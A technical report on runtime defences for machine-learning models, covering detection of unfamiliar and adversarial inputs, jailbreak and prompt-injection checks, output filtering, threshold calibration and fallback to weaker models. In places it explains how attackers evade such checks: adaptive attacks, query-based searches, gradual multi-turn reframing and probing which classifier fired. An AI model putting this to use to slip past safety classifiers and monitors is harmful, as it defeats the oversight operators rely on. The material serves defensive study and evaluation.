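# Runtime defences for machine-learning models: detecting unusual and adversarial inputs, filtering outputs and limiting confidence information

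## What runtime defences do and how they are measured

A runtime defence is a check or limit applied to a machine-learning model while people are using it. The operator inspects the model's inputs, inspects its outputs, or withholds details that would help an attacker, without changing the model itself. Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the model by adding misleading examples with the correct answers to its training data, so that it handles such examples better. Runtime defences have two jobs. One is to deal with inputs unlike the training data, for which the model's answers may be worthless even if nobody meant any harm. The other is to guard against people who try to mislead the model, get forbidden help from it, copy it or extract private data from it.

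These controls have fairly settled names. *Input threats*, part of a free AI security guide from the non-profit software-security foundation OWASP, catalogues them. Five entries cover most of the controls: anomalous input handling, evasion input handling, unwanted input series handling, sensitive output handling and obscure confidence. They are easiest to understand by following a request through the system.

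### Two requests

A web service might label photographs as car, truck or dog. When a customer uploads a picture, the service returns a label with a probability, such as "truck, 0.84".

Two controls apply to the picture by itself. Anomalous input handling detects input that differs significantly from the training data, or is not valid input at all, without any knowledge of what a malicious input looks like. Evasion input handling looks for signs of deliberate manipulation in a single input. For instance, the defender might run the model on the original picture and on a slightly blurred copy, and treat a large difference between the answers as suspicious. A picture can easily be unusual without having been manipulated, or the reverse.

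Suppose the same customer uploads four hundred versions of one photograph, each a few pixels different from the last. Each picture may look normal on its own, but together they look like a search for a version that fools the model. Unwanted input series handling is the defence for this case. It works only if the operator can tell which requests come from the same person, and OWASP acknowledges two weaknesses: attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, and honest customers who test a service systematically behave much like attackers.

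The last control for this service is to obscure its confidence score, which was 0.84 here. An attacker who sees the score fall from 0.84 to 0.81 after changing the picture learns that the change helped. The service can round the score, replace it with a coarse band or remove it, as far as the customer's task allows. A doctor who relies on the probability may need to keep some of that information.

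The same stages apply to a chatbot. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and draft a reply. The employee's message is one input, and it could be a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer has ruled out. The web page is a second input, and its author may have hidden a prompt injection in it. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, placed in material the model reads, that diverts the model from its user's task. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two attacks by whose intentions they defeat, the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. Usage varies, though, and OWASP classes jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection". Its catalogue has a further entry, prompt injection I/O handling, for the text checks that both attacks require.

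For a chatbot, the series of inputs is the conversation. A model may refuse a request in the first turn but comply by the tenth after the user gradually reframes it, and a check that treats each message separately can miss this change. Sensitive output handling means scanning the chatbot's answer for personal data, passwords, access tokens and similar material, then blocking, masking or logging any matches. The photograph service had only three possible labels, so there was almost nothing to scan. For a chatbot, the check matters a good deal because it can still work after a manipulation has got past every earlier defence, though it can miss a secret that the model has reworded or encoded. A language model also computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an interface that returns those probabilities gives an attacker the same kind of feedback as the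 0.84 confidence score.

### From logits to a score

Most detectors work from numbers that the protected model already produces. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and each unit's output for a given input is its activation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, split a classifier into two parts. The feature extractor is everything up to the next-to-last layer, and the activations of that layer are the features, the model's condensed description of the picture. The final layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

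$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits for truck, car and dog are 4, 2 and 1, the softmax probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the classes the model has, so it can't assign any to "none of these". The 0.84 compares truck only with car and dog, so it is not the chance that the picture contains a truck. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an airplane because the airplane contains some feature that separates cats from dogs.

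A detector reduces each input or output to a single number, the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold set by the operator. The score may come from the logits, the features or a separate model. Below, a high score means "suspicious". Many papers instead score familiarity, for instance by taking the largest softmax probability, so a low score raises the alarm. This difference often causes confusion, but reversing the sign converts one convention into the other.

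### Reading the error rates

Suppose a detector has scored 20 attacks and 20 legitimate inputs, with the invented results below. It flags everything at or above the threshold.

| Score | Attacks with this score | Legitimate inputs with this score | True positive rate if the threshold is here | False positive rate if the threshold is here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 80% | 5% |
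| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 6 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. With the threshold at 0.7, it flags 16 of the 20 attacks (10 + 6), or 80%. When the task is to find unusual inputs rather than attacks, the true positive rate is the share of unusual inputs flagged. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs flagged, which at the same threshold is 1 of 20, or 5%. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, traces the name to wartime radar.

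AUROC, the area under that curve, summarises the table in one number that doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate input, with a tie counting as half. The table's 20 attacks and 20 legitimate inputs make 400 pairs. The ten attacks at 0.9 score higher than all 20 legitimate inputs, which contributes 200. Each of the six at 0.7 scores higher than 19 and ties with one, which adds 117. The three at 0.5 add 52.5 and the one at 0.3 adds 13. The total is 382.5 out of 400, an AUROC of about 0.96. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

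Papers on detecting unusual inputs often also report the false positive rate at 95% true positives. This is the share of harmless inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the attacks. In the table, that threshold is 0.5 and the false positive rate is 20%.

So the same detector has an AUROC of 0.96 but flags one in five legitimate inputs when its threshold is set to catch 19 of 20 attacks. AUROC summarises the whole curve, including thresholds that no operator would choose, while a live service runs at one point on it. Google recommends AUROC for comparing two models on a roughly balanced dataset, and says the choice of threshold should depend on how harmful false positives are compared with false negatives. Real traffic is seldom balanced, and when attacks are rare, a much smaller share of alarms is genuine. With only 20 legitimate inputs, this test also can't measure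 a false positive rate between zero and 5%, which makes it far too coarse for a service with a million requests a day.

### Unfamiliar inputs and misleading ones

It is not always obvious what should count as a positive in such a table. OWASP warns about this in relation to anomalous input handling: "Not all anomalous input is malicious, and not all malicious input is anomalous." Three kinds of difficult input show why both statements are true.

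Semantic shift occurs when an input belongs to a class the model was not trained to recognise, such as a photo of a horse uploaded to the service that has only the labels car, truck and dog. None of those labels is right, so the best the system can do is decline to answer. Researchers also distinguish near cases, which resemble a known class, from far ones. The horse is perhaps a near case because it looks a little like a dog, while a page of handwriting is a far one.

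In covariate shift, a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a truck in heavy snow, a cartoon of a truck or a truck seen through a dirty lens. The input still has a correct label, which a good model should give, so whether an alarm is useful depends on whether the model still classifies the input correctly. OWASP gives the example of a self-driving car that encounters a newly released car model. The input is new but still a car, and the system may do best to carry on. A test that counts every snowy truck as a positive therefore rewards a detector for raising an alarm on inputs the model might have classified correctly. Readers who see an AUROC for out-of-distribution detection (detecting inputs from a different distribution than the training data) should first check which kind of shift it refers to.

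An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. For images, researchers usually put a limit on the alteration. If $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one and $f$ the classifier, and $f$ labels $x$ correctly, the attacker looks for an $x'$ such that

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

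In words, the label changes although the distance between the two pictures is at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon). The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel value, with $p = 2$ the straight-line length of the whole change, and with $p = 0$ the number of values that differ. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) gives an L2 distance ($p = 2$) of less than 1.5 as an example of a properly stated limit. The changes this limit allows depend on the picture. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each runs from 0 to 1, the attacker can shift all of them by about 0.027, which is hard to notice, or change two of them from one extreme to the other.

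According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), the limit reflects practical constraints, such as an attacker's need to stay unnoticed, and lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. Real attackers need not stay within it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing web pages, which sent the images it was unsure about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such images, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring, without any optimisation. These changes can be far larger than any usual $\varepsilon$, so tests within the limit do not cover them. Text is even harder to fit into the formula, because words do not vary continuously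 and the altered sentence has to keep its meaning.

### What the attacker knows

Any claim that a defence works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A white-box attacker sees the model's internals, including its parameters, and can compute exactly how changing each pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns. If that includes scores, the attacker can estimate the same information by comparing the scores of two very similar inputs. A label-only attacker sees just the final decision and must search for the boundary at which it changes. This is slower, though perhaps less so than a defender would hope. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques, including label-only ones, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. "Gray-box" covers everything between white-box and black-box access, such as knowing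 the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker can also avoid querying the target repeatedly by using a transfer attack, which means preparing the input on a similar model and sending the target only the finished result. The target's operator then has no series of queries to detect.

These levels describe what an attacker knows about the model. An attacker may also know about the defence, and for runtime defences this often determines whether an attack succeeds. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how a particular defence works and designs the attack against it. For the photograph service, that means looking for a picture that the model mislabels and the detector gives a low score.

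The assumption that an attacker knows how a defence works follows Kerckhoffs' principle, from 1883, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies this principle to machine learning and rejects the assumption that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even where the attacker has only black-box access to the model. A defender may still hide the particular random values that a defence draws, provided there is good reason to think they can stay hidden and the attacker knows the distribution they come from. The paper also argues that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but that the reverse does not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that any credible threat model must at least give the attacker knowledge of the architecture and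 training algorithm, and the ability to query the model.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero.

Researchers disagree more about how much computing power a test should allow the attacker than about how much knowledge. *Obfuscated Gradients* rules out artificial limits on computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise discount any protection that a day on a cluster of graphics processors would overcome. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs*, by contrast, argues that the threat model should include the effort of attack and defence. For a detector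 of single inputs, the strict view seems right, since the attacker can do the slow work in private and needs to succeed only once. It fits less well for rate limits, query-series detection and rounded confidence scores. Those controls exist to make an attack slower and more expensive, so a test should report how many extra queries they force on an attacker who knows about them.

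## Setting a threshold and deciding what an alarm triggers

An operator needs more than test results to set a detector's threshold, and should first write down what the defence has to stop, the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm, and how many tries an attacker gets. The statement of what to stop should be specific enough to test, such as "no customer gets a car labelled as a truck by altering a few pixels" for the photograph service, rather than "no bad inputs".

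The costs can be rough, because only their ratio matters. If a miss costs $C_M$, a false alarm costs $C_F$ and an input has probability $q$ of being an attack, an alarm lowers the expected cost when

$$q\,C_M > (1-q)\,C_F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should act on anything with at least a 0.1% chance of being an attack. But the harm from a false alarm, $C_F$, depends on what the alarm triggers. A two-second delay harms a customer much less than a closed account does, so the operator has to choose the threshold and the response together, and may want several thresholds, with harsher responses at higher probabilities of attack.

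### A threshold from clean traffic

Few detectors produce a trustworthy $q$, so operators usually fix the false positive rate instead. They run the finished detector on inputs they know to be legitimate and set the threshold so that only the target share of scores exceeds it. With 2,000 legitimate inputs and a target of 1%, the threshold goes just below the 20th highest score, and the detector flags anything above it. This procedure needs no examples of attacks, which are scarce and may not resemble future ones.

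Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply a standard version of this method, conformal calibration, to email filtering. For a new input $x$ with score $s(x)$ and $n$ clean scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, they compute

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and raise an alarm when $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target rate. Roughly, $p$ is the share of clean inputs that look at least as suspicious as the new one. It is not the probability that the new input is legitimate. If live legitimate traffic and the clean sample are random draws from the same source, a legitimate input triggers an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$.

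Since $p$ can't fall below $1/(n+1)$, a target of 0.05% needs at least 1,999 clean cases. With fewer, the detector never raises an alarm. The guarantee holds only on average over the clean samples the operator might have drawn. With exactly 1,999 cases, the threshold is the highest clean score, and there is about a 37% chance that the live false-alarm rate exceeds 0.05%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) contrasts this average guarantee with a stricter rule, which accepts a threshold only if an upper confidence bound on the risk meets the target. The stricter rule suits cases in which a single violation would be serious and calibration data are plentiful.

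*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives one bound of the stricter kind. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ clean cases, a threshold set for a target rate $q$ has a true rate of at most $q + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2m)}$. (Here $q$ is not the probability of an attack.) The bound holds for any distribution of scores, but it is too loose for small targets. With 2,000 cases and $\delta = 5\%$, the added term is about 3 percentage points, which is sixty times a target of 0.05%.

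Thresholds are also hard to set when a model returns only a few distinct scores. Bista and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing or spam, and it returned only 11 distinct values across the whole corpus. A threshold tuned for 1% false positives on one set of emails gave 4% on another. Two common ways of recalibrating scores, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, changed nothing, because neither can separate emails that share a score. Conformal calibration on 2,000 legitimate emails lowered the false-positive rate to 0.8%, but the share of phishing and spam emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct values, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to deploy. Averaging three randomised answers per email gave finer scores and raised the share caught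 to 73.2%, with about 0.5% false positives.

All of this assumes that future legitimate traffic will resemble the clean sample. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that flags an AI agent's email reply when it repeats too much of the material the agent has read. He set a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 2%, and the detector raised none on the 192 calibration replies from each of two models. On replies to newly worded requests for the same kinds of task, it wrongly flagged 15 of 192 from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. A clean sample therefore needs to cover the different ways people use a service. Bista and colleagues point out that samples of confirmed-legitimate cases often don't, because somebody had a reason to confirm those cases and not others.

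### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 100,000 is an attack. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% catches 95 of the 100 daily attacks. The number of false alarms depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. The last column below is based on a review time of two minutes per alarm.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
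|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | 0.1% | 3,300 hours |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% | 170 hours |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% | 6.5 hours |

The share of real alarms follows from Bayes' theorem. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks (the base rate), and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

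Computer security researchers encountered this problem long ago. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson thought nobody would bother to react to them. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits the performance of such systems.

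The same holds for the service above. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would add five true alarms a day, while halving a false positive rate of 0.05% would remove 2,500 false ones. A looser threshold is sometimes better, though. If allowing a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.05% raised detection from 90% to 95%, the service would stop five more attacks a day but raise 95,000 more false alarms. That is not worthwhile for a photograph service, but it may be if a single attack could help somebody make a biological weapon and a false alarm only triggers a second automated check.

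### How many cases a small rate needs

A test of the false positive rate should use clean cases that were not used to set the threshold. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no alarms in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$. With no alarms in 6,000 clean cases, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.05%, but cannot tell whether it is 0.04% or 0.004%.

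Measuring the rate takes far more data. For a 95% confidence interval that extends a tenth of the rate to either side, the operator needs

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\,(1-p)}{0.1^2\,p}$$

which comes to about 770,000 cases for $p = 0.05\%$. Nobody can label that many by hand, but nobody has to. A sample of live traffic that size would produce roughly 385 false alarms and, at the base rate above, contain about eight attacks. Reviewers can read just the flagged requests and discard the real attacks. This shortcut fails for misses, since a missed attack never reaches the reviewers.

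The rule also works for the miss rate. To claim with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks, a tester needs to run about 300 attacks without a miss. The attacks have to be distinct, because rewordings of one idea will probably all succeed or all fail.

### What repetition does to a miss rate

If each attempt evades detection with probability $m$, independently of the others, an attacker has a $1-(1-m)^k$ chance of succeeding at least once in $k$ attempts. With a 1% miss rate, that chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299. At one attempt a minute, 69 attempts take just over an hour, so a rate limit alone does little to stop an attacker who needs so few.

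Repeated attempts are not independent in practice, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If a detector always gives the same input the same score, a request it has blocked once will be blocked every time it is repeated. Anthropic relies on this in the programming interface for its Claude models. *Refusals and fallback* describes how, after a safety classifier declines a request and another model answers it, the system can send the rest of that conversation straight to the second model. The stated reason is that a new attempt "would predictably be declined again". Randomness in the protected model weakens this defence, because the same prompt may produce a different answer for an output filter to judge.

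Attackers learn from each refusal what doesn't work, so the fiftieth try may be much more likely to succeed than the first. An average miss rate also hides differences between attacks. A rate of 1% could mean that every attack succeeds once in a hundred tries, or that one attack in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. In the second case, anyone who finds a working attack can reuse it and share it. Testers should therefore report success rates per attack and per attacker as well as per try.

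The operator can also penalise failed tries by closing accounts. Suppose each try succeeds 1% of the time and each blocked try carries a 5% chance of losing the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is then $0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05)$, or about 17%, whereas with unlimited tries the attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually. The attack now needs about six accounts on average, so the defence depends on how well the operator can stop people from opening new ones.

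### Combining detectors

If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss the same attack $0.1^3 = 0.1\%$ of the time. Without independence, the joint miss rate can be as high as 10%. Suppose 5% of attacks use an odd format that none of the detectors can read, and the detectors err independently on everything else. Each detector still misses 10% of attacks overall, but all three miss just over 5%, fifty times the rate under independence. An attacker who discovers the odd format can use it to evade all three detectors every time.

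Three detectors that each have a false positive rate of 1% can together flag up to 3% of legitimate requests if any one of them can trigger the response. To keep the total within 0.05%, each would have to run at a false positive rate of about 0.017%, where it catches fewer attacks. A fair test therefore compares the combination with the best single detector at the same total false positive rate. Ideally, the detectors would miss different attacks but raise false alarms on the same requests.

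Developers can try to build detectors that cover each other's gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) pairs a filter on a language model's answers with one on its inputs, which looks for attempts to get around the output filter. OpenAI described a more varied set of defences in *Path to Astra* (2026), its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it, and detects and disrupts abuse offline. A later review of logs can catch problems that a real-time filter has no time to check for, but it can't withdraw an answer already given.

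Detectors can also work in series, so that the system acts only if a second detector confirms the first one's alarm. This makes false alarms rarer, but the system misses any attack that fools either detector. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight first check sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more computation, and the system refuses 0.05% of requests. A false alarm at the first stage only uses extra computing time, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low.

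### What an alarm can trigger

The possible responses differ in what they cost an innocent user and in how much an attacker can learn from them.

| Response | Cost to a legitimate user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Loses the answer, though rewording may help | That this input triggers an alarm, and more if the refusal gives a reason |
| Abstain ("cannot classify this picture") | Loses an answer that may have been correct | Roughly where the detector draws its line |
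| Send to a person | Waits, and a reviewer may read private material | Little until the decision arrives |
| Hand over to a more limited model | Gets a weaker answer | That a check fired, if the operator announces the switch |
| Log silently | Nothing at once, but some loss of privacy | Nothing |
| Suspend the account | Loses the service, even for unrelated work | That recent activity crossed a limit, but not always which request did |

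Bista and colleagues choose the response to each email by its $p$-value. An email with $p$ above 0.10 passes, one between 0.01 and 0.10 goes to an analyst, and one between 0.005 and 0.01 goes to a specialist. The system blocks anything lower, but staff can reverse the block. These bands may suit a company's inbox. At 10 million requests a day, they would send to staff or block up to a million legitimate requests, so a large service has to lower every boundary or replace the analyst with another automated check.

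Who should review an alarm also depends on whether the suspect is the model or the user. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may ask users to review a flagged action, while a task sent through the programming interface stops. Asking the user makes sense when the model might do something the user never authorised, but it is useless when the user is the attacker.

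Silent logging lets the attack succeed, and OWASP considers it enough only where confidence in the alarm is low or the possible harm negligible. It is useful because it lets the operator consider several alarms together. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. A simple policy would wait for a user's second alarm before acting. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, somebody who sends 20 requests a day has about a 1% daily chance of at least one false alarm, but only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of two or more. Those figures assume that false alarms occur at random. In practice, they are concentrated among people whose honest work resembles an attack, such as security testers, who would reach the second alarm quickly.

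A false alarm is more serious when it leads to suspension, so OpenAI takes smaller steps first. For GPT-5, OpenAI may hold back a suspicious user's answer until extra checks finish. An organisation that repeatedly exceeds the risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. Companies that build on the model can attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each of their own users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of every customer of the company. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock such an identifier, which makes a false alarm at this step very harmful. Under the milder rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, suspensions are temporary, human review and warnings come before an individual user is suspended, and customers can appeal before a seven-day period ends.

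A hidden response gives an attacker the least information, but Anthropic's experience shows that it can damage users' trust. In June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers accused the company of sabotage, and within a day or so it promised to make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. The argument about probing is sound,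 but the 0.03% figure is a poor measure of the harm, because users who don't know which answers are weakened have reason to doubt all of them and can't report false alarms they don't see.

### Falling back to another model

Since that reversal, flagged requests of this kind to Fable 5 visibly go to a less capable model. If the second model fails to refuse a harmful request, the harm is limited to what that model can do. False alarms are also less disruptive, so the developer can use a broader classifier. The fallback helps only where the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. If the weaker model could give the same forbidden help, protection depends entirely on that model's own safeguards.

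Anthropic chooses the fallback for a flagged request by the model in use and the subject. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5's flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology go to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic calls these safeguards "intentionally broad", tells security workers to expect frequent fallbacks and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology. The rules for Opus 5 are narrower, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. It has no fallback for biology because Anthropic judges it less capable of risky research than Fable 5. Attempts to extract Opus 5's internal reasoning are blocked without a fallback.

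Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model automatically when a classifier fires, unless the user has turned this off. The app displays a notice and the name of the model that answered, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes back. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can cause a fallback even when the user's own message would not. Somebody could presumably degrade another person's service this way by planting suspicious text. Developers using the API have to request fallbacks. Otherwise they receive a refusal that usually includes the subject area, which helps them handle it but also lets an attacker learn which classifier fired.

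Anthropic charges for some refusals that come before any output, so repeated attempts cost money. It charges if the refusal concerns biology, the development of advanced language models or the extraction of reasoning, but not if it concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in the categories it charges for, and that the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Where false alarms are common, the same charge would fall mostly on honest customers.

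OpenAI has also used fallbacks, with more weight on the account's history. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rerouted suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* announced a plan to move most checks from whole accounts to single requests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead let users either wait for an additional check or retry with a faster, weaker model. An account with many recent flags could still face extra checks on all its requests, including those about other subjects. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that the additional checks were later extended to ChatGPT.

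Fallbacks complicate testing as well. If a tester sends 100 hard questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 answers 30 of them, the result doesn't measure either model alone. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, Inspect, therefore records which model produced each answer, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*.

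## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

When a customer of the photograph service uploads a picture of a horse, the detector usually has to flag it as unfamiliar without having been trained on any horses. Most methods compute a score from the logits or features of the trained classifier, which they leave unmodified. These methods, called post-hoc, are easy to add to a running service because they need no retraining and don't change the classifier's accuracy.

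### Scores from the logits

The oldest of these scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a baseline. It treats an input as suspicious if the classifier's top probability is low:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits (the log-sum-exp):

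$$s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Suppose the service produces the logits (3, 2.5, 2) for one picture and (10, 9.5, 9) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the probabilities are too, and MSP gives both pictures the same score, 0.51. But the log-sum-exp is 3.7 for the first picture and 10.7 for the second, so the first is much less familiar by the energy score.

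The two scores can also rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose one picture has logits of (6, 0, 0), which give a top probability of 0.995 and a log-sum-exp of 6.0, and a second has logits of (7, 6.9, 6.8), which give 0.37 and 8.0. MSP rates the second picture as less familiar, while the energy score rates the first as less familiar. They disagree because $\log \max_k p_k$ equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, so MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly raise that level for familiar inputs. The level is often higher for them anyway, but only experiments can show whether this holds for a particular model.

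Both scores need nothing except the logits. If a supplier's classifier returns only probabilities, the operator can compute MSP but not the energy score.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the nearest known class. The operator runs the training set through the model and computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, together with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around the class means and which of them vary together. For a new input with features $h$,

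$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The covariance makes the distance depend on how large a deviation is relative to normal variation. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first feature and 25 in the second.

This method needs access to the features, labelled training data and a decent estimate of the covariance. The covariance estimate is the weak point because, with 2,048 features, $\Sigma$ has about 2.1 million separate entries, and inverting it magnifies errors in directions in which the features hardly vary. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses the common remedy of adding a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. A variant called Mahalanobis++ first scales every feature vector to the same length. Another, relative Mahalanobis, subtracts the distance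 to a single distribution fitted to all classes together, so that variation common to every class counts for less.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It is the distance from the input's features to the $k$-th closest training example, usually after scaling all vectors to length 1:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \hat h - \hat h_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

This method needs no labels, but the operator has to store the training features and search them for each request. Storing 2,048 features for each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, takes about 10 gigabytes before compression.

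### Embedding distance for text

The same distances work for text once a language model has turned each passage into a vector, called an embedding. The operator of a tax helpline could embed a few thousand past questions and flag any new question far from all of them. This catches a request for a poem more easily than a dishonest question about tax, which may use the same words as an honest one.

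Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested such detectors on postings from internet newsgroups, using the language model RoBERTa. For an unseen group about Macintosh hardware, every detector trained only on familiar postings had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.60. A linear classifier trained with the true labels reached 0.88, so the model contained information about the difference, but the detectors failed to use it without labels.

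Logit scores can do even worse on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from two other datasets. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar pairs, MSP and the energy score missed about 95% of the pairs in one dataset and over 80% in the other. The 95% figure is less alarming because the pairs in that dataset, which came from image captions, had the same three possible answers as the training data, so the model may have classified many of them correctly.

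### Benchmark results for near and far data

Most published tests use an ImageNet-1k classifier, with ImageNet's validation images as the familiar inputs and images from other collections as the unfamiliar ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) follows the usual grouping, in which SSB-hard and NINCO are near sets and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O are far sets.

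These papers usually count familiar inputs as the positives. Their "FPR95" is therefore the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. In this report's terms, FPR95 is the miss rate at a false positive rate of 5%.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight.

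| Unfamiliar images | Usual group | Best miss rate at 5% false positives | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-OOD | Near | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% | 0.842 |

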